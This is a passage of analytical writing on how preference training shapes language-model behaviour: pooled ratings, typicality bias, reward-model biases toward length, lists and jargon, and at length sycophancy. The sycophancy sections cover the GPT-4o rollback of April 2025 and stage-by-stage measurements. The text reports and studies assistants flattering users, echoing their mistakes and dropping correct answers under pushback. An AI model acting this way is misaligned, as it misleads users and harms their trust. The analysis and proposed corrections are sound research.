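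The comparison with voting is also limited because an election can have only one winner, while an assistant can ask a grieving user whether they are religious or give different replies to different people. A consensus answer therefore makes most sense as a default when the assistant knows nothing about the user and a wrong guess would hurt. Those conditions apply to the first reply to a bereaved stranger but not to a request for a poem, yet a single reward model fitted to pooled labels scores replies in both cases by the same rule.

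### How much average utility is lost

The examples above show that pooling can lower average utility, but not by how much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out limits on how large the reduction can be in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had.

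Gölz and colleagues' users choose with some randomness, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues' raters always choose the response they value more, however small the difference. Each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1, and picks x over y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). Here k, which the researchers write as β but which is unrelated to the KL coefficient, measures how reliably users pick what they value more. If they choose their favourite response over their least favourite 99% of the time, k is about 4.6.

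Because of this randomness, the data reflect some of the strength of people's preferences, which can reverse the Pell Grant result. Suppose the 20% who need information about the grant value it by 1 more than the alternative, while the others value the alternative by just 0.05 more. At k = 4.6, the low-income students choose the grant information 99% of the time, but the others reject it only 56% of the time because they hardly care. The grant information then wins 55% of all comparisons. Whether pooling neglects strong needs therefore depends partly on how people with weak preferences choose. The ten-person repeat test described earlier fits the more hopeful assumption, that they choose partly at random, but can't settle the matter.

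Even with this help, some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about k/2 when k is large, and 2.34 at k = 4.6. Their proof uses a distinctive answer. Suppose 10% of users give one answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 90% give that answer 0 and every other answer about 0.047. At k = 4.6, every comparison then splits evenly, because the minority's reliable choices cancel out the majority's near-random ones. The distinctive answer has an average utility of 0.10, against 0.043 for the rest, but the data give no clue which answer it is.

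Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case distortion is then at most D², or about 5.5 at k = 4.6, and grows at least as fast as k. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee of D by looking for a policy whose responses would win at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy. In the grief example without a KL penalty, it would always give P, since P beats both rivals, so a better guarantee on average utility doesn't imply more varied answers.

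Gölz and colleagues started an argument by proving that distortion can grow exponentially with k under RLHF with a KL limit, which is closer to how developers use RLHF. A numerical version of their construction shows how this can happen, with k = 10 and three answers, a, b and c. Of every 1,000 users, 999 assign a utility of 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b. The remaining user assigns 1 to b and 0 to a and c. Answer c appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as either a or b, but the reference model almost never writes c.

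Nearly every comparison involving a or b is then against c, and both almost always lose. The 999 users pick a over c only about once in 8,000 tries, so the one unusual user noticeably affects the totals, and b wins slightly more often than a. The reward model therefore ranks b above a. The assistant can't give c, which has the highest reward, because the KL limit keeps it close to the reference model. It has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b, whose average utility is 0.001, about a hundredth of a's.

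The paper notes that this construction needs comparison data that look very different from what the reference model writes, and leaves open what happens when the two match. It also shows that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, took up the open question. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The 2026 paper analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within fixed limits, and concludes that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and isn't a basic property of RLHF. In what it calls a representative regime, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to k × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the reference model. When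 the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times k, which is the best possible rate.

Because B is a logarithm, even large mismatches have a limited effect. If some answer appears in the comparison data ten times as often as the reference model writes it, B is at least 2.3, and if it appears a thousand times as often, B is at least 6.9. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is consistent with the earlier exponential example, which relies on an extreme mismatch and unclipped rewards, but the later result makes that example look much less typical of RLHF.

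Developers who use comparisons between other companies' models may have a substantial mismatch, while those who sample from their own model should have a small one. On this analysis, sampling from one's own model is safer for average utility. But Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF only with the best policy that the KL limit allows. If the reference model almost never writes the prayer, a policy that often wrote it would probably fall outside the limit, so failing to provide it wouldn't count as a loss. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient when users differ, and an assistant could meet their standard perfectly while never giving some users the answer they would have valued most.

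## How a taste for familiar and polished text enters the reward

Pooling favours a compromise only when raters want different things, but preference training could narrow an assistant's answers even if all raters had the same tastes, as long as they leaned towards familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them before (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge easily read text as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters bring these habits to preference data. They call the result typicality bias, a tendency to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers.

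### From a slight taste to one dominant answer

To include this bias in the mathematics, Zhang, Yu and colleagues needed a measure of how conventional a text is. They used the log-probability that a base model gives it, because a base model learns from a huge body of text which wordings are common. The reward for a response y is then

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how well the response does the task, and α is the weight raters give to familiarity. If α is zero, only r_true counts. The derivation uses the reference model to measure familiarity, although in practice the reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning.

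The best policy under the KL objective multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). With the new reward, and leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, this gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp((α/β) ln π_ref(y))

The last factor is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

When several answers are equally good, their quality factors are equal and cancel. The policy then produces each answer with probability proportional to its reference probability raised to the power 1 + α/β.

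Suppose the reference model produces one of three equally funny jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. Raising 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the sixth power and rescaling gives about 95%, 4% and 0.4%.

| Joke | Reference model | No typicality bias, any β | α = 0.5, β = 1 | α = 0.5, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 50% | 50% | 58% | 95% |
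| Middle | 30% | 30% | 27% | 4% |
| Rarest | 20% | 20% | 15% | 0.4% |

A rater with α = 0.5 has only a mild taste for familiar text and would choose the most common joke over the rarest 61% of the time, but the trained assistant tells the most common joke about 244 times as often as the rarest. It would tell both equally often only if the rarest were funny enough for a rater with no taste for the familiar to pick it 63% of the time. Typicality bias also means that weakening the KL penalty makes the more common of two equally good answers more dominant, whereas without the bias they would keep the reference model's ratio however weak the penalty was.

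Raters may enjoy familiar jokes, but each label comes from a single comparison of two jokes, so it can't reflect how much people enjoy the same joke the fifth time they hear it. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of an assistant that is asked for a coffee joke five times and each time tells the one about the coffee that got mugged.

Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the raters' taste for familiar and polished text from the reward, because a reward model that learned their choices perfectly would learn that taste too. More data can help in supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) found that models moved towards a target population's level of variety as they learned from more of its responses, whether they started out too uniform or too varied.

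### How firm the estimate is

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. People had rated each HelpSteer response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then tested whether the response to which a base model assigned the higher per-token probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

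The more typical response did tend to get the higher rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 using another, GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating. When the researchers instead used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

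Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it is less clear that familiarity caused the higher ratings. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, more relevant or more complete, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to the better-written answer. Some of the estimated α could then reflect real quality that the correctness rating did not capture.

A second test has the same weakness. The researchers gave five base models 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and found that the models rated the chosen response as more probable in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, always above chance. This test didn't match the responses on correctness, so base models may find good answers more probable than bad ones. Agreement was also about as high on a dataset labelled by GPT-4 as on the human ratings in HelpSteer2, so whatever the test measures isn't specific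 to people.

The estimates of α can't be used directly in the exponent 1 + α/β either, because they describe the effect of the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, the two differ by a factor of 200. The α of 0.5 in the coffee example is therefore an illustration, even though it looks close to the measured value.

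If a reward model learned the preference at its measured size, it would give a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival a reward about 0.35 higher. At β = 0.1, that would multiply the response's odds against the rival by about 33, on top of any lead it already had in the reference model. So even a modest bias could matter a good deal if it is real.

A taste for familiar text would probably affect wording more than ideas. The probability a base model assigns to a response depends on every word in it, so an unusual recommendation in ordinary prose might lose little reward, and less than a conventional one in an odd voice. The looser goldfish poem is therefore at greater risk of losing reward than the advice to resign on Monday.

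### Features that reward models favour more than people do

A response can also earn reward for its length, layout or vocabulary even when these don't make it better. Researchers can change these features one at a time, which makes them easier to study than familiarity. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses pairs of responses that differ in one feature to test length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

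For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it contained more of the feature. For example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then turned that version back into an ordinary answer, so that both answers in the pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

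The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People mostly agreed with the models about lists, but not about vagueness and jargon. The researchers suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong, which would make vagueness an easy way for an answer to avoid objections.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also reports how the presence of a feature correlated with which response was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The reward model clearly favoured features that people slightly disliked overall.

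The reward models' training data contained only weak signs of such tastes. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. A reward model can therefore turn a slight human preference into a consistent one.

Part of the reason is that a reward model always gives the same text the same score. If it has learned a small bonus for jargon, it will always score the response with jargon higher when two responses differ in nothing else, whereas people with the same slight taste would choose that response only slightly more than half the time. The correlations record only which response won, not by how much, so they don't show that the bonus was too large. But even a small bonus would decide best-of-N selection between otherwise equal responses, just as a large one would, and at β = 0.1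 the KL objective would turn a 54.4% preference into about 85%.

Consistency doesn't explain why people disliked jargon in the test while labels in the training data slightly favoured it. A plausible explanation is that jargon usually appears alongside other qualities. An expert's answer may contain both technical terms and real knowledge, and it may have won the comparison because of the knowledge. In the test pairs, the jargon came with no extra knowledge and was easier to notice.

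To correct the reward models, the researchers took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. Training on these pairs taught the reward models not to give extra reward for the feature. Their rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench barely changed.

Disagreement between the reward models and people fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, by 17.1. For length, it fell by only 3.4. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models' preference for lists already roughly matched people's and training on the new pairs weakened it. Disagreement about sycophancy also rose slightly. Correcting a bias therefore requires knowing how strongly people prefer the feature, as well as how strongly the reward model does. On average, the corrected models still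 disagreed with people on 32.5% of these pairs.

### Which biases a simple correction removes

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried a correction that needs no retraining. The internal state from which a reward model calculates its score is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these states over wordy correct answers, did the same for concise correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, that tracks wordiness. Before the model calculates a score, the method removes the part of the state h that lies along p:

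h_new = h − (p · h) p

Here p has length 1, and p · h measures how far the state extends in that direction. The same method works for any feature if researchers can collect contrasting examples of it.

Researchers tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, because padding a correct solution doesn't make it wrong. The oldest reward model favoured padding, as expected. Several newer ones, which their developers had trained not to reward length, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Removing the length direction reduced both faults. When each reward model had to pick the best of many solutions, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

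The correction also reduced a bias against admitting uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models even scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. A reward model can penalise admissions of uncertainty and still reward vagueness, another kind of hedging, because a vague answer makes broad claims without admitting doubt. The questions in the study had known answers, so confidence was easier to justify than it would be in advice about leaving a job.

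A third bias, towards answers in a particular position in a list of options, shrank in three of the five models. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Sycophancy was harder to remove because the direction that tracked agreement with the user also carried information about whether the user was right.

The researchers made no comparable correction for the last bias, a preference for the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each response was under one model than under a panel of others, and compared this with its reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in size, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Some were positive and others negative, so the reward models favoured some models' styles and penalised others. The measure subtracts what is probable under all the models, so it leaves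 out the general familiarity that Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe. Still, the correlations suggest that a reward model can favour one developer's style, which an assistant could then learn.

Fein and colleagues didn't examine how much a policy picks up any of these biases during training. Their results show which faults a developer can easily remove from the reward, but not how much removing them would change the assistant.

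### What clinicians choose

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether raters with more expertise are less likely to be swayed by polish, using 26,804 comparisons by at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. The clinicians compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote them. They also rated answers from −2 to 2 on criteria that included harmlessness and accuracy, with −1 or below meaning a clinically significant failure.

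The models that clinicians preferred weren't reliably the safest. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first on preference but failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second, with 7.2%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last among the 12 models listed, although its rate was only 6.8%. In the listed figures, preference rank has almost no correlation with failures on harmlessness. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61, which doesn't match those figures. However, the models answered different questions, and some had to interpret images of heart traces, a task on which nearly 90% of answers failed. A ranking across models is therefore weak evidence about what clinicians reward.

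The 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician also rated both answers are more informative. Clinicians rarely rated their chosen answer as less safe (4.0% of cases) or less accurate (2.1%) than the other, but they often rated it as no safer (46.0%) or no more accurate (39.0%). In 19.8% of cases, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

In most of these cases the two answers were equally safe, so choosing between them on other grounds wasn't a mistake. But when answers tie, other features can determine the label. Typicality bias works the same way, as a tie-breaker between answers of equal quality.

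Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit on which 0 means the features don't help and higher values mean better predictions. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. "Surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. Whether an answer refused or told the user to seek care made almost no difference.

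The researchers conclude that surface features influence preference slightly more than safety does. That reading is harsh, because the surface features include clarity and completeness as the clinicians themselves rated them, and in medicine an incomplete answer may leave out a warning sign. Surface features and safety ratings also overlap heavily, since their separate scores add up to far more than their combined score of 0.731, so the data can't cleanly separate polish from substance. Both matter, since surface features add 0.18 to what safety ratings already predict, and safety ratings add 0.14 to what surface features predict.

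Winning answers tended to be longer, but longer answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as shorter ones (49.6% against 24.1%). Harder cases probably get longer answers, so length may not have caused the errors. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to favour longer answers without learning how often they are wrong.

### Emotional wording in summaries

Training may also remove strong feeling. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They scored the emotional tone of each summary with an automatic classifier and measured how much the scores varied. A phrase such as "deeply concerning" might become a neutral statement of fact, and many such changes would make the scores vary less.

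After supervised fine-tuning alone, the variance was 0.210. It fell to 0.121 after PPO at β = 0.1 and to 0.168 after DPO at the same β. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the PPO versions more neutral. The researchers suggest that neutral wording is a safe choice when raters' preferences are uncertain. If raters differ more over emotional wording than over plain wording, pooling their preferences would again favour the answer that few people object to, even without a shared taste for neutral prose.

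Their explanation, that the KL penalty is the cause, is harder to accept. They base it partly on the variance, which fell further as β rose, from 0.184 at β = 0.05 to 0.073 at β = 0.2. But a larger β should keep the policy closer to the reference model, whose summaries varied the most. They also say the penalty accounts for about 82% of the pressure against emotional words. In their results, however, each component's positive and negative shares add up to one, so the 82% seems to be the negative share of the penalty's own effect. The loss of emotion may well be real, but these results don't establish its cause.

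Commercial products show a similar pattern. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) reports that three AI browsers toned down the anger in 56.1% of articles that expressed it, and added anger to only 2.3% of those that didn't. The study compares the finished products' summaries with the original articles, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of summarising, which always leaves something out.

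## How training on approval leads to agreeing with the user

Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what that user believes, whereas lists and familiar phrases appeal to raters whoever wrote the prompt. Someone who thinks that unused muscle turns into fat may like an answer that says so, while someone else would recognise it as wrong. A reward model can still learn to favour agreement, because its input includes the prompt as well as the response, and prompts often show what the user believes.

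### What raters and reward models preferred in 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions that users said they liked. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

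The developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness and empathy, then used those features to predict which response the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but at β = 0.1 the KL objective would turn a 56–44 preference into about 92–8.

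Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. The 95% also partly reflects a preference for fuller answers, since the bare corrections gave no details.

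Crowd workers usually chose the correction with an explanation too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistaken belief and couldn't look anything up. Some were probably fooled by a persuasive answer rather than pleased by flattery, and collecting more labels from people in the same position wouldn't solve that.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users and repeat their mistakes. Best-of-N selection with the same reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

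### When optimisation makes agreement more common

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain how the same kind of training can make a model either more or less likely to agree with the user. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. The average of A over the reference model's responses is then the share that agree.

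The KL objective multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model. The new share of agreeing responses is therefore the average of A × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share gives

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing responses have larger values of exp(r/β), on average, than correcting ones. Training then makes agreement more common. When the covariance is negative, training makes it less common. If a is the share of the reference model's responses that agree, the same result is

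change in agreement = a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over correcting ones.

Suppose the reference model agrees with the muscle claim 40% of the time, and every agreeing response gets a reward of 0.2 while every correction gets 0. At β = 0.1, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1 and Z is 3.56, so agreement rises to 83%. If the reference model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, agreement would have risen to only 0.7%. A biased reward therefore has much less effect on a model that already gives the right answer almost every time.

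When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then approximately

a(1 − a) × (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of corrections) / β

and its direction depends only on which group has the higher mean reward. At β = 10, the same example gives a rise of about half a percentage point.

Stronger optimisation can reverse this effect, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually good, have a reward of 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak optimisation favours agreement. But once β falls below about 3.3, the excellent corrections raise the average weight of corrections above that of agreeing responses, and agreement becomes less common than in the reference model. Rare agreeing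 answers with very high rewards could instead make agreement more common.

### From raters' choices to the reward

The mean rewards depend on how often raters choose agreement over correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for an agreeing response minus the reward for a correction is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose the agreeing one. Averaging this over all pairs that contain one response of each kind gives the difference between the two mean rewards. If raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in every such pair, the difference is 0.20, the same difference that raised agreement from 40% to 83%.

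The average has to be over log-odds rather than win rates, because agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have the lower mean reward if they are nearly certain to lose a few.

The result is exact only if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices. If it doesn't, the raters' bias has to be large enough to outweigh the errors in the fit. For example, suppose all the actual and predicted win rates lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are wrong by two percentage points on average. Agreement is then guaranteed the higher mean reward if the raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response are above 0.22, which corresponds to choosing it about 56% of the time.

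A bias towards agreeing with the user needn't favour either side of a debate. Raters could prefer the agreeing response whether the user calls climate change a hoax or exaggerates what scientists have found. Balancing the opinions in the prompts wouldn't remove the bias, because the reward model could still learn to score agreement highly.

### Testing public reward models

To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added either a user's belief or a challenge to the assistant's first answer to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 responses.

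Agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for the small and large reward models. A model instructed to support the user will probably also sound warmer and more confident, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length, so part of the difference in reward may have come from those. Not every prompt contained a real mistake; in one, the user asked the assistant for its favourite colour and suggested blue.

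The researchers then divided the prompts by whether sycophantic or non-sycophantic responses had the higher mean reward, and applied best-of-N selection to a separate model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. They had based the split on another model's responses, so these results tested its predictions on new data.

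This is good evidence that preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. On most of the prompts, the reward favoured correction, and stronger selection made the answers more accurate. The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts, the size of the reward differences and how often the model agreed to begin with, and it can still be harmful. In the same study, a publicly available model trained with PPO was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the fine-tuned model it started from, although one pair of models can't show how typical that is.

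### A penalty for agreement

The researchers also derived a correction to the reward, which applies to prompts that express a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA, where λ = β ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, λ is zero, because training would reduce agreement anyway. Otherwise, the penalty divides exp(r/β) by m₁/m₀ for every agreeing response. This makes the two averages equal and the covariance zero, so training doesn't change the share of agreeing responses. In the muscle example, λ is 0.2, the same as the advantage that agreeing responses had.

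*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training. The penalty lowers the reward of all agreeing responses by the same amount, so the better-written ones still score higher than the others. But it only prevents sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level, so the assistant in the example would still agree with the muscle claim 40% of the time.

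Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. This penalty keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement on some prompts could still rise.

Either version needs a way to detect whether a response agrees with the user, which could be an AI judge, a small classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal state. Some agreement is hard to detect, as when a response includes only evidence for the user's view without stating agreement. The policy might also learn to agree in ways the detector misses. And developers have to know which beliefs are false, or they will penalise the assistant for agreeing with users who are right. Fein and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to remove sycophancy from reward models.

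The researchers did not train an assistant with this penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who lowered sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, which gives the general approach some support. It is still untested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of an assistant's other qualities than a cruder one.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

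Raters may choose answers that agree with the user for two reasons. They may find the answer kind or supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and choose the answer that matches it. The second reason should matter most when the rater also wrote the prompt, since the belief in the prompt is then usually the rater's own.

The researchers therefore conjecture that raters who label answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards, and more sycophantic assistants, than independent raters do. They didn't test this, which would require giving both groups the same prompts and responses. The conjecture is plausible, but using independent raters wouldn't eliminate sycophancy, because the independent crowd workers in the study by Sharma and colleagues still sometimes chose the answer that agreed with the user.

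### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT are also judging answers to their own prompts. OpenAI used these clicks as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, which it released over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

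OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that post to 29 April. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI added that the update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Its early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

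The thumbs-up ratings in this incident, which is often cited as a failure of RLHF, differ from preference pairs. Each rates one response with no alternative beside it, and they come only from users who choose to click and who follow no instructions about what to reward. OpenAI also didn't say how much of its primary signal came from paired comparisons. If much of it did, the comparisons may have been restraining sycophancy rather than causing it. Even the role of the thumbs data is the company's judgment rather than a measured effect, because OpenAI released several changes together and published no experiment that separated them.

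Paired comparisons played a part in OpenAI's decision to launch the update. The company had tested it on a small number of users and looked at their clicks, usage and choices between side-by-side responses. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. If people enjoy having an assistant agree with them, asking which version they prefer is a poor way to find out whether it agrees too much.

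OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Measurements from 2026

Developers now publish some of their own measurements of sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 5.5 for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, across about 4,000 investigations of each. Both scores are low, but Anthropic designed the audit, and the published averages have no error bars. Scores for finished models also can't show which stage of training caused the sycophancy that remains.

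To measure how sycophancy changes during training, researchers need models whose developers release a copy after each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether three such model families abandoned correct answers under pushback, agreed with users' stated opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice. The table gives the rate of sycophantic responses at each stage.

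| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
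| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the rate in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the rate rose by an average of only 0.3 points. On personal advice, it had already risen by 27 to 35 points by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The biggest later increase, 11.7 points on opinions in Olmo 3, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage meant to reward correct answers.

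The preference data still seem to push models towards agreement. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal state that tracks sycophancy. In all three model families, the chosen responses lay further along it, on average, than the rejected ones. This fits the 2023 findings about raters, but the push had little visible effect on models that had already learned to agree.

These results appear to conflict with *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which reports that sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The tests must differ a good deal, because a rate that more than doubles has to start below 50%, and Yang and colleagues measured rates between 60% and 84% before DPO.

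Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show how much the choice of test can matter. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models and measured, in log-odds, how strongly each model preferred its own answer to a wrong alternative and how much a user's suggestion reduced that preference. If a suggestion reduces it by 3 units, a model that started at 2 changes its answer and a model that started at 5 doesn't, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Post-training made the preferences much stronger, so a finished model can change its answer less often, and look more resistant, simply because it is more confident.

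In one study, base models already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Post-training mostly kept this ranking. But when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned its answer more often than its base model did. Even on the fifth of questions where they had favoured their answers by the widest margins, the post-trained models abandoned between 6% and 52% of correct answers.

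This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning in the two model families with an available copy from that stage. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in Olmo 2. The base models in the study by Yang and colleagues gave in to pushback far more often, but the user's objections in that study escalated to include reasons and citations, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Both studies compared training stages only in models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger assistants may behave differently.

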